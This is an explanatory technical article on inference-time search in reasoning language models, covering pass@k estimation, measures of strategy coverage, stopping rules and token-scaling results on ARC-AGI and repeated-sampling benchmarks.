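# Do reasoning models search widely enough? Inference-time efficiency and coverage of the solution space

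## What does it mean for a reasoning model to search for a solution?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and the other major AI companies followed. These models solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic that earlier systems could not, and they use far more computation on each question. People often describe that extra computation as a search in which the model tries an idea, drops it and tries another. Asking whether models search widely enough assumes that this description fits.

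### Tokens, chains of thought and training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a short word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the choice is random, two runs on the same question can proceed quite differently. A complete run, ending in an answer, is called a sample or attempt, and the number of tokens it uses is the main measure of the computation the answer requires.

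Researchers call the text a reasoning model writes before its answer a chain of thought. *What Is Reasoning* (2026), a programmer's blog post, explains how this works in OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and inspect. The model writes its chain of thought and its answer in one stream of text, separated by special markers. The reasoning effort, which sets how long the model should work, is a line in its instructions, such as "Reasoning: low", that the model has learned to follow. The chain of thought often looks like a person's notes, but Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, warn against assuming that it therefore records the steps a person would take.

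Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, and have it generate many attempts at each. The training algorithm then makes the token choices in successful attempts more probable. The RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives two small examples. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if it answers 77, and a model asked to write a Fibonacci function gets a reward of 1 if the code passes its test. The reward depends only on the outcome and nobody scripts the working, so a habit such as double-checking survives training because right answers tend to follow it. Rewarding whatever works can also make a model's attempts more alike. OpenAI says its models learn in training to "try different strategies, and recognize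 their mistakes".

### A puzzle with three candidate rules

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the nonprofit ARC Prize now runs. ARC Prize explains that in the first two versions, the solver usually sees about three pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, and then applies that rule to a new input. Every cell has to be right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes an example small enough to print here. Each number stands for a colour, 0 marks an empty cell, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

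| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

One possible rule is "fill the grid with the colour of the bottom-left cell". It works for examples 2 and 3 but fails on example 1, where that cell is empty. Another is "fill the grid with the colour in the left column". This fits all three examples, but the test input has nothing in its left column. The right rule is "fill the grid with the one colour that appears anywhere", which gives a grid of 8s.

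Each of these rules is a candidate program, meaning a procedure, in code or plain English, that takes an input grid and produces an output grid. The search space is the set of all candidates. Ten colours in four cells allow only 10,000 answers to this puzzle, but there is no limit to the number of rules. Some ARC solvers make the space manageable by trying only combinations of operations from a small programming language for grids (rotate, mirror, fill). With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and ten billion five-step ones. Chollet calls this growth "combinatorial explosion", and it is why he has long wanted a neural network to guide the search.

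The left-column rule also shows that a check can be incomplete. The worked examples serve as a verifier, the means of telling a correct candidate from a wrong one, but this rule fits all of them and is still wrong. A solver that stops at the first rule to fit every example may therefore stop too early. Other problems can be checked completely. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training Data Noam Brown*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave Sudoku as an example of a problem where longer thinking can help, because a solver could in theory try the possibilities one by one and would easily recognise the right one. Longer thinking doesn't help in this way with naming the capital of Bhutan, which one either knows or doesn't.

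### Three ways to spend extra tokens

A model's possible replies to a question form a tree, where each token is a fork and each finished attempt is a leaf. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this tree to distinguish three uses of extra computation that people often lump together: extending one attempt, generating more finished attempts, and choosing among unfinished ones.

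Extending one path means continuing a single chain of thought. Failed attempts stay in the text, so the model can use them. It can start with the bottom-left rule, test it on example 1, reject it and try another. But it follows only one line of reasoning at a time, and if it starts from a misconception, it can recover only by correcting the mistake later in the same chain.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyse mathematically when in-context search beats starting afresh. If a solution takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability at most *p*, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability at most *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps at 70% each, that is about one success in 1,250 attempts. Now suppose the model reviews each failed attempt and marks one step as the mistake, which makes that step less probable next time. If it marks the earliest wrong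 step often enough, everything that would have followed from that step becomes improbable too. The number of attempts needed then grows only polynomially with the number of steps, instead of exponentially as it does with fresh attempts. If the model catches only mistakes in the second half of the chain, the chance of a correct first step does not improve for the first 2^(n/2) rounds, or 1,024 rounds in the 20-step case. In this analysis, whether a long chain is an effective search therefore depends on whether the model catches its early mistakes. The proof idealises a good deal, for instance by assuming that the model never resumes from a step it has already marked as wrong.

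Collecting more leaves means running the model many times on the same question and then choosing among the answers by a vote, a verifier or a second model that scores them. Independent attempts rule nothing out in advance, so any answer to which the model gives a reasonable probability will eventually turn up. But no attempt uses what another found, so if nine attempts in ten begin with the same wrong idea, about ninety in a hundred will too. The correct answer must also be chosen once it is found. If more attempts settle on the left-column rule than on the correct one, a vote returns the wrong answer. Hariri and colleagues add that an incomplete verifier lets through more false positives as the number of attempts grows, and that a learned scorer can end up picking whichever answer its errors favor most.

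Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared one long chain with many separate attempts at equal computation, using small models they trained for the purpose. One model learned from transcripts of a systematic search, including dead ends, and worked through each problem in a single chain. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many attempts, getting credit if any was right. The separate attempts did better on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target, while the single chain did better on hard Sudoku boards. The single-chain model did worse on CountDown partly because it had copied the search order in its training transcripts, including its inefficiencies. Token counts also understate the computation that long chains need, which grows with the square of their length.

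Software can search by choosing among unfinished attempts. It keeps several of them open, scores them, extends the promising ones and discards the rest. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, is one example. A good scorer saves many tokens because the software doesn't finish hopeless attempts. But if the software discards every beginning that leads to the right answer, later computation cannot recover it. Discarding is safe only when a check rejects beginnings that cannot lead to a correct answer, such as a Sudoku row with two sevens in it. Learned scores generally don't guarantee that a rejected beginning was hopeless.

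### Is a chain of thought a search?

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, which set a record on ARC-AGI-1. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argued that older language models store millions of small programs and retrieve the one that fits a question, so they fail when a task needs a program that nobody has written before. He proposed that o3 builds new programs by searching at test time over possible chains of thought, each a program in plain English, "in a fashion perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search", presumably guided by an evaluator model. He called this speculation, but it was plausible because o3 used some 57 million tokens per puzzle in its expensive configuration.

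Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued for a simpler account earlier that month. He had at first assumed that o1 ran a shallow search with a step-by-step checker. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued instead that o1 is one model writing one long chain, and that any searching happened during reinforcement learning. He said OpenAI's chart of accuracy rising with computation did not prove otherwise, because anyone could produce such a curve by sampling a model many times, grouping the answers by length and plotting each group's accuracy. After the o3 results, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) explained that model's token count in the same way. ARC Prize had reported 1,024 samples per puzzle, and 57 million tokens divided by 1,024 is about 55,000 each, a plausible length for a single chain. Lambert assumed the final answer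 was the most common one among the samples. OpenAI's Nat McAleese, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, likewise described the o models as still "just" large language models, with reinforcement learning added.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about extra tokens. If Chollet was right, a larger token budget lets the model try new candidate programs, and it should keep finding rules it had missed until the evaluator starts to choose badly. If Lambert was right, the effect depends on how the tokens are used. Extra attempts are more samples from the same distribution, so they help a lot when the right answer is already fairly probable and hardly at all when it isn't. A longer chain helps only as far as training has taught the model to use the extra length.

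Later evidence supports Lambert on the mechanism, at least for models that outsiders can examine. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, reports success with reinforcement learning but lists Monte Carlo tree search and step-by-step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. The gpt-oss format, a single stream of text, also supports Lambert's account. The details of closed models remain private. In April 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* reported that the publicly released o3 was a different model from the preview, and still called any account of its inner workings speculative. A few months later, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed long chains, recombination of knowledge within a chain, and voting among parallel samples as techniques used across the industry,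 but noted that nobody outside a laboratory could be sure which system used which.

Chollet's broader idea has held up better than his guess about the mechanism. ARC Prize (2025) still treats a chain of thought as a program in natural language, and longer chains as allowing more exploration and checking. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet himself came to speak of "test-time adaptation", which includes writing chains of thought among other methods. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, had already argued that o1 has no explicit search algorithm, but that reinforcement learning trains it to do "implicit search" in its text. On that view, nothing in the software ensures that a chain will consider a second candidate solution, so researchers have to measure whether a particular model does so on a particular problem.

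### Efficiency without more searching

Inference-time efficiency is how few tokens, or how little money, a model needs to reach a given level of success. ARC Prize also counts speed. A more efficient model has room to search more widely, but a model can become more efficient in several ways that don't involve more searching, and some that involve less.

A model may need fewer attempts because it guesses better. In the CountDown experiment, a game with four numbers has 1,152 possible paths, yet the model that had learned only from correct solutions solved most problems in fewer than ten attempts, exploring few of those paths. A model may also stop doing unnecessary work. ARC Prize found that o3 used more tokens at high effort than at medium effort to reach the same answers, and on one puzzle Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Or the provider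 may cut its prices, which lowers the cost of an answer without changing how the model reaches it.

Token counts can also understate search, because a model may weigh candidates without writing them down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Its probabilities spread over several options, concentrated on one and then, in 32% of cases, shifted to another, all without visible reasoning. Qin and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they removed one step of each search from the training transcripts. The model trained on the shortened transcripts did about as well on CountDown as the one trained only on correct solutions.

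So a falling token count does not show how many candidates a model considered. On the 2×2 puzzle, a model that goes straight to "the one colour that appears anywhere" succeeds in a few tokens after examining a single rule. If it instead starts with the left-column rule and stops as soon as the three examples fit, it fails in just as few tokens.

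## How can we measure how much of the space was covered, and how much is enough?

Researchers usually measure the breadth of a model's search by running the model many times on the same problem and examining its outputs. The most common measure is just whether at least one attempt was correct.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed automatic tests. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems in a single attempt and wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of them in 100 attempts.

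If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues showed three sample problems on which Codex had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Ten attempts would raise those rates to nearly 100%, 84% and 5%.

In practice nobody knows *p*. One could make exactly *k* attempts at each problem and count the problems with a success, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, *n*, counted the correct ones, *c*, and computed

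1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The bottom of the fraction counts every group of *k* attempts that one could pick out of the *n*, and the top counts the groups that consist entirely of failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 3, there are 120 groups, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 64/120, or 53%.

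Putting the observed success rate *c*/*n* straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ underestimates pass@*k* on average. In the same example, it gives 49%. Suppose a model is right half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and we test it with two attempts. Over many repetitions of this test, the formula of Chen and colleagues averages 75%, while the shortcut averages 62.5%.

The pass@k formula needs at least *k* independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a misuse in which evaluators count a single program's test cases as the *n* attempts, which confuses how thoroughly they tested one answer with how many answers the model gave. Successive ideas within one chain of thought are not independent attempts, because each one follows from what the model has already written. Pass@k therefore measures breadth across separate samples and does not directly measure the search within a single chain.

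It also assumes that somebody can pick out the right attempt. When Chen and colleagues stopped using the tests to choose and instead took the program the model gave the highest average probability per token, the share of problems solved fell from 77.5% to 44.5%.

### Two models, one misleading score

Suppose two models take the same test. Model A succeeds 50% of the time on half of the problems and never on the rest. Model B succeeds 20% of the time on every problem.

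| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 36% |
| 3 | 44% | 49% |
| 5 | 48% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |

With one attempt per problem, model A scores higher than model B. By the third attempt model B is ahead, and by the tenth model A has nearly reached its ceiling of 50% while model B is still improving. Single-attempt accuracy is the average of *p* over the problems, so it can be the same for a model that is good at half the test and one that has a modest chance on every problem. Researchers who train reasoning models have found real pairs of models whose accuracy curves cross like this.

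Some papers summarise the curve in one number. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the curve's average height between one attempt and a chosen maximum. With a maximum of ten attempts, model A scores 0.46 and model B scores 0.65. The result depends on the maximum, and with only two attempts model A would be ahead.

By the same formula, raising a problem's success rate *p* adds most to coverage when *p* is close to zero. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the rate at which pass@k rises with *p* as *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹. At ten attempts, raising the success rate from 50% to 51% adds about 0.02 percentage points to pass@k, raising it from 20% to 21% adds 1.3 points, and raising it from zero to 1% adds nearly ten. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get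 Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that for large *k* the shape of the average curve depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero.

The same model can behave like either A or B depending on its settings. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, and a higher temperature makes attempts more varied but individually less reliable. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

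Real tests contain both kinds of problem. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort 80 times on each of 3,600 questions from 72 fields of graduate-level knowledge. Its average accuracy was 45%. It answered 341 questions correctly all 80 times. It never answered 650 of them correctly, so its pass@80, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once, was 82%.

### Problems, answers and strategies

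Researchers use "coverage" for at least three quantities: the share of problems solved, the number of distinct answers produced, and the number of distinct strategies tried. A model can score well on one and badly on another.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, which is the same as pass@k. Anyone with a verifier can measure it. But coverage doesn't measure how many different methods a model tries. A model that always uses the same method scores 100% if that method solves every problem in the test. A verifier that accepts some wrong answers also inflates coverage.

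Counting distinct answers takes little more than a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, so that 0.5 and 1/2 match. For ARC-AGI, a program compares the output grids cell by cell. The count can be lower or higher than the number of different ideas the model tried. In the 2×2 puzzle, the bottom-left rule and the left-column rule both leave the test grid empty, so two ideas produce one answer. In an arithmetic problem, a model that always uses the same method but often makes mistakes may produce ten different answers from one idea.

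When most people ask how widely a model searches, they mean how many strategies it tries, but strategies are the hardest thing to count. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the equation *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0. Two attempts may look different because one writes out every step of the quadratic formula and the other simplifies at once, but both use the same strategy. An attempt that factors the left side into (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) uses a different strategy.

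*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic measures handle this. It counted two correct solutions as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or took different viewpoints (for example, coordinates rather than classical geometry). Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees then judged 80 pairs of solutions, with two people judging each pair. Even with this written definition, the two disagreed on 20% of the pairs.

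The usual automatic measures compare either the short runs of text that two solutions share or their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Correct solutions to a problem tend to repeat the same given conditions and set-up (the median word overlap was 61%), which obscured real differences in method under both measures. Both also exaggerated differences in wording. When the researchers made local changes such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, two versions of one approach came out further apart than two solutions that used different approaches. Most of a wider set of measures could tell a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but did much worse at telling two approaches from three.

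Lee and colleagues got better results by asking a strong language model to group the correct solutions to each problem by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the human judges had agreed with each other. They use such groups to compute cov@N, the expected number of distinct approaches among *N* correct solutions. On problems chosen because at least three approaches work, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.96 approaches in 16 correct solutions. After standard reinforcement learning it averaged 1.76, although its pass@32 rose from 66.5% to 71.7%.

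Hu and colleagues measure strategy coverage against a list compiled by people. They collected published solutions to 20 hard competition problems, merged those that shared a core idea, and calculated what share of the listed methods a model found in 32 attempts. On one geometry problem, an off-the-shelf model found two of the five listed methods. A share is easier to interpret than a count, but this one gives no credit for methods that nobody has written up. Compiling the list also takes a lot of expert labour, which is why the test had only 20 problems.

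Both of these strategy measures leave out failed attempts, so a model that tries six approaches and gets one to work scores the same as a model that tries only that one. This is a serious omission when judging a search, because most of a search consists of discarded candidates. Finding them requires reading the chains of thought.

### What zero successes can show

Gpt-oss failed all 80 attempts on each of 650 questions, but that does not mean it cannot solve them. If the chance of success on a question is *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Zero successes in *n* attempts is therefore evidence, at the 95% level, that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no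 cases of an effect does not show that a treatment is free of it.

For 80 attempts the limit is about 3.7%. If a model succeeds on a question 1% of the time, there is a 45% chance that all 80 attempts fail, yet a thousand attempts would almost certainly solve it. Some of the 650 may be like this and others may be out of reach at any realistic budget, but we cannot tell which are which from 80 attempts.

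Detecting rarer successes takes many samples. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with *n* samples per problem, a success rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero. To study up to 10,000 attempts, the paper used at least 16,384 samples per problem from every model, about 500 million in total on one set of school mathematics problems.

The same limit can make a new method look better than it is. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* proposes a way to make a model's samples less alike, and reports its gains separately for easy and hard problems. Coverage rose by 54 percentage points on the 61 school mathematics problems that the ordinary method had never solved. The gain was zero on problems that the ordinary method solved more than 35% of the time. The formula predicts this pattern, but some of the gain on the 61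 problems would have appeared if the researchers had run the ordinary method again. A problem can land in the never-solved group through bad luck, and a rerun can then only raise its score.

Instead of drawing more samples, researchers can extrapolate. The estimator of Chen and colleagues is undefined when *k* exceeds *n*, so Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a smooth curve, the beta distribution, to the success rates of all the problems in a test. They use it to predict pass@k for unsampled values of *k*, and they draw most of their samples from the hardest problems, since those determine the result. Their predictions were closer to the results from 10,000 real samples per problem than those of earlier methods, which mostly extended a straight line on a logarithmic plot. But the method assumes that every problem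 has some chance of success above zero, so the predicted pass@k must eventually reach 100%. For model A, it would predict slow progress on problems that the model will never solve, and the samples cannot show whether a given test contains such problems.

### Estimating candidates that have not appeared

Counting the strategies a model tried doesn't tell us what fraction of the possible strategies it covered, because we don't know the total. If 20 attempts at a puzzle produce five different rules, the model might be capable of producing only those five, or five hundred. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. They found that the probability that the next draw will be something new is roughly the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws.

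Suppose twelve of the 20 attempts give the left-column rule, five give the one-colour rule, and three give other rules that appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that attempt 21 gives a new rule is 3/20, or 15%. This works because if we removed one of the 20 attempts at random, there would be a 3/20 chance that its rule was missing from the other 19, since only three rules appear once.

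The estimate is unreliable when there are few draws, as *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) points out when using it to decide when to stop restarting a clustering algorithm. It covers only what this model would produce under these settings, so it leaves out any rule the model has practically no chance of writing. It also depends heavily on how candidates are grouped. If a text-matching measure counts every rewording as a new strategy, the sample fills with items seen only once, and the search appears to have barely begun.

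For a solver, it is often more useful to estimate the chance that the next attempt will bring a new *good* candidate. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) adapts the estimate by counting only the "interesting" items seen once, which for ARC-AGI could mean rules that fit every worked example. If the attempts have produced none, the estimate is zero, and the rule of three is more useful. The same rule can also limit the estimated chance of finding anything new. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses it to decide when to stop collecting records of an AI agent's conversations. If 150 in a row bring no new kind of decision, then with 95% confidence fewer than 2% of future ones will. The confidence level is only approximate if one checks after every conversation instead of fixing the number beforehand.

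Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next sample will show something new, but not how many rules remain unseen. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how many mathematical theorems a language model could name in total. The researchers asked models 30,000 times to list theorems, checked the names against reference sites, merged duplicates, and extrapolated from how many theorems had appeared once, twice and so on. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189, because more of the theorems GPT-4o named appeared rarely in its answers. As with models A and B, the ranking reverses when the estimate includes what further sampling would find.

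The researchers tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one to three times the size of the visible part, but the totals extrapolate to a hundred times the data, far beyond the range tested. Theorems are also easier to count because they have names. Li and colleagues say that the method could in principle count proof techniques too, but that machines cannot yet reliably identify which techniques a proof uses, which they leave as an open problem.

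### How much is enough?

The strictest standard is full enumeration, in which the solver examines every candidate or proves that the ones it skipped cannot be right. Only this standard can establish that no solution exists. It is practical for small spaces, such as the 10,000 two-step programs in a language of 100 grid operations. For most problems it takes too much computation, and strong performance does not require it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares IBM's Deep Blue, which evaluated more than a hundred million chess positions a second, with AlphaGo. AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, a more complex game, while evaluating far fewer positions, because neural networks guided its search toward promising moves.

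A second standard is reaching a correct candidate with high probability. If *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is known, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/*p* attempts (exactly 14 when *p* is 20% and 299 when it is 1%). But a solver facing a new problem doesn't know *p*, and a run of failures only gives an upper bound on it. A 95% target therefore makes sense for a class of problems on which somebody has measured pass@k, but much less sense for a single problem that remains unsolved.

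Without a verifier, the solver can't check whether it has succeeded. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) proposes sampling until the probability that the leading answer is the model's most likely answer passes a chosen level, such as 95%. Voting then needs fewer samples, but the confidence level applies only to which answer the model is most likely to give, and that answer can still be wrong.

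The economic standard is to stop when the next attempt is worth less than it costs. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) takes this standard from Pandora's box, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman studied in the 1970s. Each box costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown value, and the player keeps only the best prize found. The optimal rule is to stop once the best prize reaches a threshold, the value at which the expected improvement from one more box equals the cost of opening it. With a language model, each attempt is a box and the spread of prizes is unknown, so the researchers estimate the threshold as they go and err on the high side to avoid stopping too early. On two collections of requests to AI assistants, with another model scoring the replies, this method matched the average score of a fixed number of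 attempts while using 15–35% fewer attempts.

When a verifier simply passes or fails each attempt, the rule reduces to comparing *p* times the value of a solution with the cost of an attempt. If a solved puzzle is worth $5 and an attempt costs 10 cents, another attempt is worthwhile when *p* is above 2%. How many failures to allow before stopping depends on how one estimates *p*. The rule of three gives an upper bound on *p*, which falls to 2% after 150 failures. Hariri and colleagues by default start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, which puts the chance of success at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and reaches 2% after 48. If attempts cost one cent each, the limits rise to 1,500 failures under the rule of three and 498 under Hariri and colleagues' default. A solver that follows this rule should therefore search longer on hard problems when attempts become cheaper.

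The right standard depends on the claim. A guarantee of coverage requires full enumeration. Claims that more tokens solve more problems, or that training has narrowed what a model can reach, are about the probability of finding a correct candidate, and the evidence for them is pass@k over a range of *k*. A claim that the model's *ideas* have narrowed also requires a count of strategies. The economic standard applies to spending questions: whether to put token savings into wider search, whether software that launches extra attempts is worth its price, and whether a model searches widely enough for the people paying for it.

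## How many more problems do models solve when given more tokens?

Extra tokens can go into more attempts at a problem or into longer thinking within each attempt. Most measurements vary one at a time, and the gains differ considerably.

### o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, ARC Prize ran the preview version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private and 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, testing both sets with 6 samples per puzzle and then with 1,024.

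| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 private | 6 | 33.5 million | 56,000 | 75.7% |
| 100 private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 56,000 | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | 46,000 | 82.8% |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 23,000 | 91.5% |

Dividing total tokens by samples, as Lambert does, gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs on the private puzzles, so all the larger run's extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. On the public puzzles, the larger run's attempts were half as long as the smaller run's.

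On the private set, making 171 times as many attempts raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize used for its estimates, the cost rose from $2,680 to $456,000, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved, compared with about $5 for a person to solve one. But the larger run also nearly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, on puzzles where ARC Prize had seen earlier language models score about 5%.

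The score counts only the answers the system submitted, so coverage could have increased more than the score did. The 1,024 samples may have included a correct grid that the system didn't submit because a wrong one was more common. OpenAI had also trained this model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

### Longer thinking in the released o3

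In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the publicly released o3, a different model, and this time varied the reasoning effort. Moving from low to medium effort raised o3's score on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 41% to 53%, and the smaller o4-mini's from 21% to 42%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same change raised o3's cost from $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle and its score from 1.9% to 2.9%, or about one more puzzle in 120.

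At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 15 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of the 37 right, but these were easier than the missing puzzles, since models using less computation also did better on them. If ARC Prize had counted the missing answers as wrong, as it did for the seven missing at medium effort, o3 would have scored about 30% at high effort. ARC Prize kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard and warned that they were unrepresentative.

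ARC Prize found that high effort used extra tokens on puzzles that medium effort could also solve, and that the answers that took longest were the most likely to be wrong. The extra thinking didn't necessarily cause the errors, because a hard puzzle makes a model both think longer and fail more often. The comparison of low with medium effort is better evidence because it uses the same puzzles. Medium effort brought a clear gain on ARC-AGI-1 and almost none on ARC-AGI-2.

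### Ten thousand attempts

A few months before the o3 preview, Brown and colleagues published a study of repeated sampling in which models from 2024 and earlier attempted mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

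Several attempts by a cheap model could also beat one attempt by an expensive one. With the same software around each model, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

A model that guesses often enough will get some answers right by luck, so Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on school mathematics problems. The reasoning was valid in more than 90% of them. Their checks on code were less reliable because the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs gave inconsistent results on the same program, but leaving those bugs out made little difference to the findings.

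Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that many of the curves were close to straight lines, so each tenfold increase in attempts added about the same number of percentage points. Curves for models from the same family had similar shapes but started at different coverage levels. A stronger model in a family therefore needs fewer attempts by a roughly constant factor. If it needs a tenth as many as a weaker model to reach 30% coverage, it also needs about a tenth as many to reach 50%.

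More attempts did not help some models on some tasks. None of the eight Pythia models solved any competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small amount of code in the models' training data.

### Where the power law comes from

These curves grow more slowly than the behavior of single problems would suggest. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is about e^(−*pk*) when *p* is small. That chance falls exponentially, so a few multiples of 1/*p* attempts should usually be enough to solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall for each of 128 mathematics problems in the data of Brown and colleagues, but the failure rate averaged over the same problems fell much more slowly, as a power of *k*.

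The reason is that success rates differ enormously from problem to problem. Take a test with equal numbers of problems at success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The expected share solved is:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

With ten attempts per problem, a model solves most of the problems where each attempt has a 10% chance of success. With a hundred, it solves nearly all of those and most of the problems where the chance is 1%, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds most of the next group, so the average solve rate climbs steadily even though the rate for each group rises quickly and then levels off.

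The general result needs one assumption: that near zero, the density of problems with success rate *p* is about *C p*^(*b* − 1). The constant *b* describes the hard end of the test, and a smaller *b* means that more of the problems have tiny success rates. The average failure after *k* attempts is

∫ (1 − *p*)ᵏ *C p*^(*b* − 1) d*p*.

For large *k*, only problems with small *p* are still failing, so (1 − *p*)ᵏ can be replaced by e^(−*pk*). The short derivation in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) then substitutes *z* = *pk*. Since *p* = *z*/*k* and d*p* = d*z*/*k*, all the factors of *k* come out in front:

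average failure ≈ *k*^(−*b*) · *C* ∫ e^(−*z*) *z*^(*b* − 1) d*z*.

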